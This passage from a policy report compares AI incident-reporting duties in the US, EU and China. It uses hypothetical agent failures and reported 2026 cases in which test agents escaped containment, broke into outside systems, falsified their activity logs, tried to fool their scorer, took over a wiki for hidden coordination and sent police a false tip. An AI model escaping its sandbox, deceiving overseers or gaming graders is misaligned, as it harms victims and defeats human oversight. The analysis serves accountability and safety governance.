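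It can be hard to establish who gave the instruction. If the Portuguese agent deleted the records on its own initiative, against the hospital's instructions, that was probably a control incident. If it followed a command that an attacker had hidden in an email, the deletion counts as an instructed action under the guidance, even though the damage to patients would be the same. Investigators need the agent's full logs to distinguish the two cases, so the agencies ask companies to collect and keep such evidence.

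Under the last three practices, companies coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that companies can report both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA, and that the guidance calls for root cause analysis. A company that followed all of this would produce a much more useful record than SB 53 requires. The company would also give plaintiffs and prosecutors more to use against it, and it has no legal duty to take that risk.

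The guidance also leaves a scale for incident severity to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

### What is binding, and whether Congress may replace it

Only the state laws give developers of frontier models a clear legal duty to report incidents. President Trump has called the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it.

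The nearest thing to a general federal duty is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA expected to finish the necessary rule by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November. The duty to report will fall on the operator that suffers an attack. If an AI agent breaks into a power company, the power company will have to report, but the agent's developer will not unless it also runs critical infrastructure.

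The administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them in 2025 but dropped it. That December, an executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would replace existing and future state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. Neither had set aside the three reporting laws by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta still expected New York's and Illinois' to take effect on schedule. If a federal law overrode all three without requiring reports itself, the country would have no mandatory reporting on frontier models.

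SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and breaking that standard violates California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that opted in. The federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state might not learn of the incidents.

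### One injury in Portugal, three American states

Suppose that in March 2027, the Portuguese hospital's agent moves on to medication schedules, ignores a command to stop, and gives a patient a double dose. The patient is injured but survives. The developer is a large frontier developer in San Francisco that operates in all three states. It learns of the incident at nine on a Monday morning.

If other patients are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority by Tuesday morning. It must report to one office in New York and two in Illinois by Thursday morning, assuming that their laws, like California's, set no limit on where an injury occurs. The report to California's Office of Emergency Services isn't due until the Tuesday two weeks later, but the developer should send it the same report on Thursday. No federal statute clearly requires the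 developer to report to the federal government. If each state later publishes a count of incidents, anyone who adds the three counts together will count the patient three times.

The Californian report may not help Portugal much. The form covers only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The developer may add information later but is not required to do so or to explain the cause.

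SB 53 does not require officials to inform foreign governments. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027, the Office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information. A Portuguese regulator may learn from it how many incidents there were, but not which product to switch off.

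The 24-hour warning is the most likely to reach authorities in another country. The developer must send it to an authority "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and the law does not restrict this to American authorities. If the patients in danger are in Lisbon, a Portuguese authority seems appropriate. However, the same sentence includes thephrase "as required by law", so the developer could argue that it only has to warn authorities named in some other law.

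The hospital could also report the incident directly to California, because SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident and does not require them to live in the state. The Office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. The law's protections for the developer's staff who assess these risks cover disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to foreign regulators.

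### Agents and open models outside the laws

All of these duties depend on how much computing power went into a model. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this is the wrong test for AI agents. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. New York's law also set up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

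Their strongest evidence is a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread between devices. A less persuasive example is Muse, an agent system from Meta that quickly reached more than four million users. Meta is a large company, so the state laws would already cover the model behind Muse if it passed the computing threshold. They would still miss most of the harm it might do because of their harm thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars, which a different test for models would not change.

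The developer of an open frontier model, which anyone can download and run, has a duty to report incidents but cannot see what happens on other people's computers. A hospital or business that runs the model can see what happens but has no duty to report, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, as CSIS notes. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They also want it to be cheap, since the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, gives them incentives to mislead testers and investigators. If so, a developer may wrongly conclude that its model did not deceive it.

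The computing threshold lets a company work out before training whether the law will apply. California's Department of Technology must consider this when it reviews the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. A test based on autonomy and tools would follow the danger more closely, but whether the law applied could change whenever a customer connected the model to a new system. One solution would be to keep the threshold for models and place a separate duty on companies that sell or run agents, much as the EU separates models from systems.

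In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that more legislation may be needed. For now, none of the three laws would require anyone to report a worm like Toronto's if somebody built it on a model below the threshold and released it, even if it caused more than a billion dollars in damage.

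## Reporting an AI incident in China

China's main rule on incident reporting covers damage to networks and does not mention AI or computing power. Under this rule, if a worm like Toronto's cost a Chinese company 5 million yuan (about $700,000), the company would have four hours to report it. Separate rules cover what generative AI services produce and require their providers to report illegal content. If an AI system fails without damaging a network or producing illegal content, there is usually no duty to report.

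### The 2025 cybersecurity reporting measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. The main duties already existed in China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). The Measures put the incident grades, reporting deadlines and recipients of reports in one place.

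The Measures bind "network operators", meaning the owners and managers of networks and the companies that provide network services. Chinese law defines a network so broadly that the term probably includes companies in every industry, according to *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Foreign companies count too if they operate networks or provide online services in China. The Measures therefore probably apply to a hospital that runs an AI agent and to a company that sells the agent as an online service, but not to a foreign developer that only published the model for download.

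A cybersecurity incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and adversely affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error or a natural disaster. It can also be a defect or failure in hardware or software, so a faulty model can cause a reportable incident without an attack.

Operators use guidelines attached to the Measures to grade each incident themselves as general, relatively large, major or particularly major. They don't have to report general incidents. The table gives some of the thresholds from Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

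| Effect | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Critical infrastructure entirely down | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Critical infrastructure's main functions down | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Party or government website offline | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours (provincial level or higher) |
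| Views of illegal content that attackers put on an official or large website | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Meeting one threshold is enough to put an incident in a grade. An incident is also relatively large if it disrupts services such as medical care, transport or shopping for more than 100,000 people. Each grade has a catch-all, without a numerical threshold, for other threats to national security, social order, economic development or the public interest.

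The deadline for the first report depends on who operates the network:

- Operators of critical information infrastructure, the systems that the government has designated as vital, have one hour to tell the police and the department that protects such infrastructure in their sector. If the incident is major or worse, those bodies must inform the national authorities within another half hour.
- Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office, which has one hour to pass a major incident to the CAC.
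- Everyone else has four hours to tell the CAC's provincial branch, which also has one hour to pass on a major incident.

News of a major incident should therefore reach Beijing within five hours of discovery, whereas the shortest fixed deadline in the EU's AI Act is two days.

The first report can be brief, covering the organisation and systems involved, the time and place, the harm so far and the response. Accounts in English disagree on when the rest is due. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, a full translation of the Measures, gives 24 hours, and the legal blog Inside Privacy gives 72. Zhong Lun's guide says only that the rest must be timely.

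Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must send a final report on its causes, the harm, the response, who was responsible, the corrections and the lessons learned. California does not require developers to explain the cause.

Operators that report late, falsely or not at all, and the individuals responsible, face heavier penalties if serious harm results. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, the most serious violations can cost a company 10 million yuan and an individual 1 million. The authorities may reduce or waive the penalty for an operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the harm and reported on time. This is closer to a safe harbour than the EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the authorities decide on leniency afterwards, so a company can't be sure of it when it reports.

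### Rules and guidance written for AI

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the generative AI regulation of August 2023, providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The regulation also requires providers to report illegal content their models produce, regardless of how much harm it causes. A provider might therefore have to report a chatbot's banned political statement even if nobody acts on it, but not dangerous medical advice that is lawful.

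China's closest thing to a reporting scheme for AI incidents is an emergency response guide issued in September 2025 by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The guide sorts incidents at generative AI services into ten categories, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. It grades them by the importance of the service and its data, the business losses and the harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Providers should report incidents at level 3 and above immediately and the rest routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. They should also hold drills and review their response after an incident. The guide is not binding, so a provider that ignores it breaks no law unless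 another rule also requires the report.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also from September 2025, isn't binding either. TC260 wrote it with CNCERT, China's computer emergency response team. It covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, which are much closer to the concerns behind California's law than illegal content is. It proposes grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is and by where and at what scale people use it. These grades can inform future rules, but a company can't use them to determine which events to report.

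China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. They find that existing rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks before release.

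Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added its first article on AI. The article provides for AI research support and better risk monitoring and safety supervision. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, tells Japanese companies that the article is a statement of principle and places no direct legal duty on most of them. Another amendment could matter more for incidents that begin abroad, because the law now covers any foreign conduct that endangers China's network security, not only harm to critical infrastructure. In serious cases, the authorities can freeze assets.

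Later documents from 2026 deal with newer uses of AI, but none of them clearly creates a general duty to report AI incidents:

- In May, the CAC and two other agencies issued the first national policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contrasts it with earlier regulation, which concentrated on registering models, moderating content and protecting data. The CAC named "unauthorized operation" and "behavioral malfunction" among the risks of agents, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026).
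- Also in May, TC260 published ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes them as a "principle-based and reference technical document".
- Since 15 July, providers of AI companions have had to restrict or suspend a service that poses major safety risks and keep records of the problem. After a security incident, officials may summon the company's head for an interview. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists these duties in detail but mentions no deadline for reporting an incident.

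### Whether China counts as having mandatory AI incident reporting

Researchers disagree about how to classify these rules. Wei and Heim wrote that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues wrote that only the EU, California and New York required or encouraged AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026.

The two papers use the term "incident reporting" differently. Wei and Heim include the requirement to report illegal content, which applies specifically to generative AI. Mengesha and colleagues look for rules about harm from AI systems, and China has no such general rule. Their claim about voluntary reporting is too strong, however, because TC260's guide had been recommending reports from generative AI services for eight months.

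China's mandatory reporting rules cover many AI failures, but there is no general duty to report an AI incident as such. A comparison that lists China as a single "yes" or "no" will therefore mislead readers. It would be better to ask separately about damage to networks, illegal content and dangerous behaviour by a model. In China, network damage is reportable if it meets the thresholds, illegal content is reportable, and dangerous model behaviour usually isn't.

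### An outage and a deception

Suppose hospitals in Chengdu use the same appointment agent as in Portugal. At nine in the morning, a faulty update stops it from working, and 150,000 people can't get medical appointments. The incident counts as relatively large because a software failure has disrupted medical care for more than 100,000 people, even though there was no attack.

The operator has until one in the afternoon to report the incident to the CAC's Sichuan branch, or until ten in the morning if the booking system is part of critical infrastructure. If the hospitals and the company that runs the agent are both network operators, both may have to report. Health regulators may require another report. If losses pass 20 million yuan, the incident counts as major and the provincial branch must tell Beijing within an hour. The final report is due 30 days after the operator has dealt with the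 incident.

The same outage would probably not be reportable in Portugal or California. If no patient was seriously harmed and the records survived, the EU would not treat it as a serious and irreversible disruption. California would require a report only if the incident involved a death or injury, or deception that raised the risk of a catastrophe. China's duty to report ordinary breakdowns is therefore the broadest of the three.

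Now suppose a hospital asks the agent to test its backups every night. The agent skips the tests and tells staff that the backups passed. No data is lost and every system keeps running.

A regulator might argue that the agent is itself a faulty application, which would bring the failure within the definition of an incident. But the failure meets none of the numerical thresholds, so the regulator would have to use the catch-all for serious threats to the public interest. That might work if hundreds of hospitals or a power grid relied on the same agent, but it seems far-fetched for one hospital.

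The AI rules probably don't require a report either. A false test result is unlikely to be illegal content, and the generative AI regulation covers services to the public, so it may not cover a tool that only hospital staff use. The rules on AI companions exclude work assistants. A policy document names "behavioral malfunction" as a risk, and the term describes the problem well, but the document does not oblige anyone to report it. Under the American federal guidance, the episode might be a control incident, which companies can report voluntarily.

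If a server fails six months later and the hospital can't restore its records, the loss may be large enough to report. The final report would then have to give the cause, and investigators might discover that the agent had been lying the whole time. That discovery would come too late to help any other hospital that had relied on the same agent and already lost its records.

### What foreign researchers can see

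China publishes its laws, standards and grading thresholds, and official or commercial English translations are often available. Incident reports go to government bodies, and the Measures don't require anyone to publish them, even in summary. Separate rules apply to incidents involving state secrets. The Cybersecurity Law does provide for the release of warnings, so lessons from an incident can become public even if the report doesn't.

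Outsiders therefore depend largely on news coverage. In March 2026, the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) recorded that misleading AI-generated content had damaged consumer trust and that platforms and an advertising association had responded. The entry is from the OECD's incident monitor, which collects media reports automatically. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English. A software failure in Chengdu that drew little attention is unlikely to appear in one.

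Even experts within China use these sources. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which had contributors from Chinese government-affiliated institutes and leading technology companies, takes its incident trends from the OECD's monitor. A global source makes sense for a global report, but the report includes no official Chinese count alongside it.

Inside Privacy reads the Measures as covering only incidents within China. If a Chinese developer's open model fails in a Portuguese hospital, the developer probably has no duty under the Measures to tell the CAC. The CAC may learn of a failure in Chengdu within hours, but the Measures do not require it to tell Portugal, and other Chinese laws limit what companies can send abroad themselves. The incident channel that Beijing and Washington agreed to set up in September 2026 would not by itself help Portugal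 either.

### Whether central collection helps China learn

The argument that China's system helps it learn quickly is based on how its rules work. One national regulator, the CAC, coordinates the reports, whereas American cybersecurity reports go to 22 federal agencies. Operators' contracts must require their security and maintenance suppliers to tell them about incidents, which should help when a supplier notices a fault first. Anyone can report an incident by calling the 12387 hotline. The final report must cover causes and lessons, so the CAC should be able to notice when the same faulty update causes incidents in different cities, such as Chengdu and Shanghai.

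Collection is not fully centralised, though. The industry ministry (MIIT) has its own emergency plan for data security incidents, the *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, with its own four grades. There is also little public evidence about what the CAC does with the reports. The rules are evidence that officials hear about incidents quickly, but not that other hospitals then change their settings.

Critics can argue that the grades are political, since a two-hour outage of a city government's website gets the same grade as a leak of a million people's personal information. The AI standards have a similar emphasis. CSET's translators say in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* that TC260's draft safety standard for generative AI mainly targeted content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. Trivium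 China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes the emergency response guide as a content control standard, although the guide also covers cyberattacks.

These priorities affect what officials hear about, but they aren't evidence that officials falsify technical reports. Most of the thresholds measure losses, people or hours, and recording political incidents need not stop anyone from recording software faults. The danger is that companies will put more effort into detecting banned content than into checking whether an agent lies about its work.

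Secrecy and blame are harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results, so other developers can't learn from them. The final incident report must say who was responsible as well as what went wrong, so its writers have the same reason to be vague as the Portuguese developer who fears a lawsuit. And because companies grade their own incidents, one that estimates its losses at 4.9 million yuan may not have to report at all. If the CAC published anonymised final reports, outsiders could at least check whether losses cluster just above the threshold and whether the explanations of cause would help another engineer.

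## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 under several reporting regimes

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly while the companies or their contractors were testing the models. No published account describes an injury, and the damage seems to have been small. The events therefore appear to fall below the high thresholds of EU and Californian law but within the much wider American federal definition of a control incident. They are a good test of how widely information about a failure spreads when no law clearly requires anyone to report it.

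### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists what they obtained, including credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

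On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It did not know whose agent it was, but it alerted the authorities, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the company's own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, compared findings with Hugging Face and told it that OpenAI's models were probably responsible. OpenAI published the news on 21 July.

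Once OpenAI made the connection, it told the victim the same day and the public the next day. But it had taken a week to notice, and there had been earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a similar test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. The responders took the store offline, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July.

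Within a day, word of the software flaw reached somebody who could fix it. There was no such route for reporting the agents' behaviour, even inside OpenAI, where the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet see the significance of the messages. If a law had covered such events, as GovAI recommends, a report on the 5 July takeover would have been due on 8 July under New York's 72-hour deadline, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even the earlier report would have helped only if an official had read it at once and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests.

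### How California and the EU handled the case

The hack did not lead to a report under California's law. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Since nobody had died or been injured, only the law's heading on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena, who examined that heading in July, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although outsiders could not yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They thought a materially increased risk of catastrophe would be the hardest element to satisfy.

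Sixteen days after the hearing, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published evidence that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. The evidence strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. The Office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, but some of the facts needed to decide whether a report was due came from an investigation that no law required. The state's Attorney General has also announced an investigation.

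Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office but doesn't say when, so outsiders can't judge whether it met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days started when OpenAI made the connection, the deadline was 25 July.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. By early September the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies worldwide, MLex reported. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether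 models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Constantin took this from the Euronews story and did not verify it independently. Fischer and Presta write that the office found OpenAI's "disclosure" insufficient, a word that could refer to the incident report or the other documents. It is also unclear whether these requests were the August ones or a later set.

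In a case like this, a request for information has an advantage over an incident report because the AI Office chooses the questions and does not first have to establish that a "serious incident" took place. It can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes. But a request would not settle the dispute over internal tests. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exclusion of pre-market testing probably puts the hack outside the Act's reporting rules, and a company could raise the same objection to a request.

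The OECD's automated monitor classed the event as an AI incident in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), because a malfunction had led directly to a cyberattack on another company's infrastructure. The monitor could apply a broad definition of an incident to press reports because nobody faced a fine as a result.

### What METR's investigation could establish

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted for one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their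 assigned task and went ahead anyway. About 7% of the transcripts METR assessed contained falsifications, all small.

Arnold and Llerena, like much of the press, had described the hack as an attempt to get the test answers. METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Another developer who had read only the first explanation might secure the answers and think the problem was solved.

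The investigation could not establish what OpenAI's managers knew and when. OpenAI set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May. The scope also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. There was so much material that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". A small part of the communication of the agents under investigation was missing from the data.

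METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report discloses. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement in drafting and editing it. They stand by their findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

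OpenAI is the main source on its own missed warnings. In its report, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The public can read about the alerts OpenAI chose to describe but cannot check whether there were others.

### The other cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins by its own models. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to the news report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*. Anthropic published the finding on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complains that Anthropic had not answered when asked whether anyone noticed unusual activity before 23 July, which the office seems to treat as the date of discovery.

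The letter includes the same question about Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Irregular had invented a company as a target, but the company's name matched a real internet domain, and some of the test environments had internet access by mistake. Because of these problems, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies in May. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents linked to Irregular.

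Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. It said it had made sure the three companies knew, but the press accounts do not give a date. It also said the break-ins caused no damage and were not a case of misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The claim about damage is hard to check while the victims remain unnamed. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) carried the story the next day, including Irregular's naming mistake. Chinese testers could therefore learn the main practical lesson from their own state news agency, which drew on an American newspaper and Irregular's earlier report.

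According to an earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government tester, disclosed another incident on 4 August, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

The delay is best documented in Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from them. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has given the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*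 (2026). The dates probably differ because it was still 18 June in California.

OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI accounted for 83 days of the delay, 54 before it recorded the case and 29 after.

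OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of program files and settings, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Information Age adds that the agent retrieved non-public data, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. The full extent of the breach was less certain in September, when *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised.

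Whether OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems is disputed. Independent security researchers said in September that the agents had targeted the software registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. If OpenAI is right, the missing EU report matters much less. The Commission knew about the case and was in contact with the company, but it lacked a formal record.

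OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, making about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. Sources contradict each other on whether OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. Euractiv wrote that it had not. The Next Web wrote that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed that OpenAI sent a report but would not say when. Both accounts seem to draw on the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Next Web's account is probably more reliable because it names the official and credits Reuters, but it leaves open whether the report came before or after outside researchers exposed the takeover.

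Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip reached American public bodies directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of the 20 visa applications to May and the other 19 to August. The May application could have served as a warning if anyone had acted on it in time. In the police case, a model posed as a person with information about an unsolved homicide. Viviani's *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the police publicly confirmed this. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July, citing a local television station, and adds that it does not seem to have diverted police resources.

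All dates in the table are in 2026. A dash means the accounts cited above give no date or do not mention a notice.

| Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim | Notice to authorities | Publication | Route of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | AI Office: yes, no date; California: none required | 16 July and 21 July | Victim, then OpenAI |
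| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | Services Australia: 10 September; Prime Minister's office and cyber security officials: nine days later | by 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI agents use RubyGems, May (attack disputed) | – | – | AI Office: aware, but no formal report | September | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, spring | weeks before 5 September | – | AI Office: disputed, no date | early September | Researchers and press, then OpenAI |
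| Anthropic models enter three organisations | about 23 July | – | AI Office: voluntary documents, no date | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model files visa forms, May and August | – | State Department: yes, no date | The victim is a federal authority | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip, 18 July | late September | early October | The victim is the police | 9 October | Police and Anthropic |
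| Gemini enters three companies, May | late July, from Irregular | yes, no date | – | 18 September | Press, then Google |

### One fault under four clocks

Most of these cases would have triggered few legal reporting deadlines. A hypothetical case involving injuries shows how these deadlines would work once triggered.

Suppose that in March 2027 an agent that arranges home deliveries of prescription medicines starts cancelling orders and ignores commands to stop. Its developer, a large frontier developer in San Francisco, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and runs the agent as a service in America and Europe. A company in Hangzhou runs its own version on a downloaded copy of the same model. Both companies discover the fault at hour 0 and switch their agents off at once. Nobody remains in immediate danger, so the American 24-hour warning does not apply. By then the fault has had these effects:

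- In California, three patients are in hospital.
- In New York, two patients are in hospital.
- In Portugal, four patients are in hospital.
- In Hangzhou, 120,000 customers are without deliveries and the company has lost 6 million yuan, but it knows of no injuries.

The Chinese incident passes two of the thresholds for the "relatively large" grade but is not "major", so the CAC's provincial branch does not have to report it to Beijing within an hour. In the EU, the reporting duty for high-risk systems still covers little or nothing in March 2027, so the report goes to the AI Office under the rules for powerful models. The table shows the legal deadline for each report, though a careful company would file sooner.

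| Authority | Must know by hour 4 | Must know by hour 72 | Must know by day 15 | May still not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC's Zhejiang branch | The systems affected, the time and place, the harm so far and the response | A fuller account, although translations differ on the deadline | Nothing further until the final report, 30 days after resolution | That the same model injured nine people abroad |
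| New York's Department of Financial Services | Nothing | That a critical safety incident took place, with a short description | Nothing further | The Chinese outage, and the number injured elsewhere |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Nothing | The date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description | The Chinese outage, the cause, and the number injured elsewhere |
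| AI Office | Nothing by a fixed deadline | Nothing by a fixed deadline | The harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the response | The Chinese outage, and what the American states have received |

At hour 4, one provincial office in China knows that a delivery service has failed, and nobody has to tell any other authority. New York receives its report 12 days before the deadlines in California and the EU. On day 15, the three Western authorities together have nine injuries on file, but each may have only those from its own jurisdiction. The developer can include all nine in every report. It can't include the Hangzhou incident unless somebody tells it, because it can't monitor downloaded copies and the Chinese rules require the operator to report to the authorities rather than to a foreign developer.

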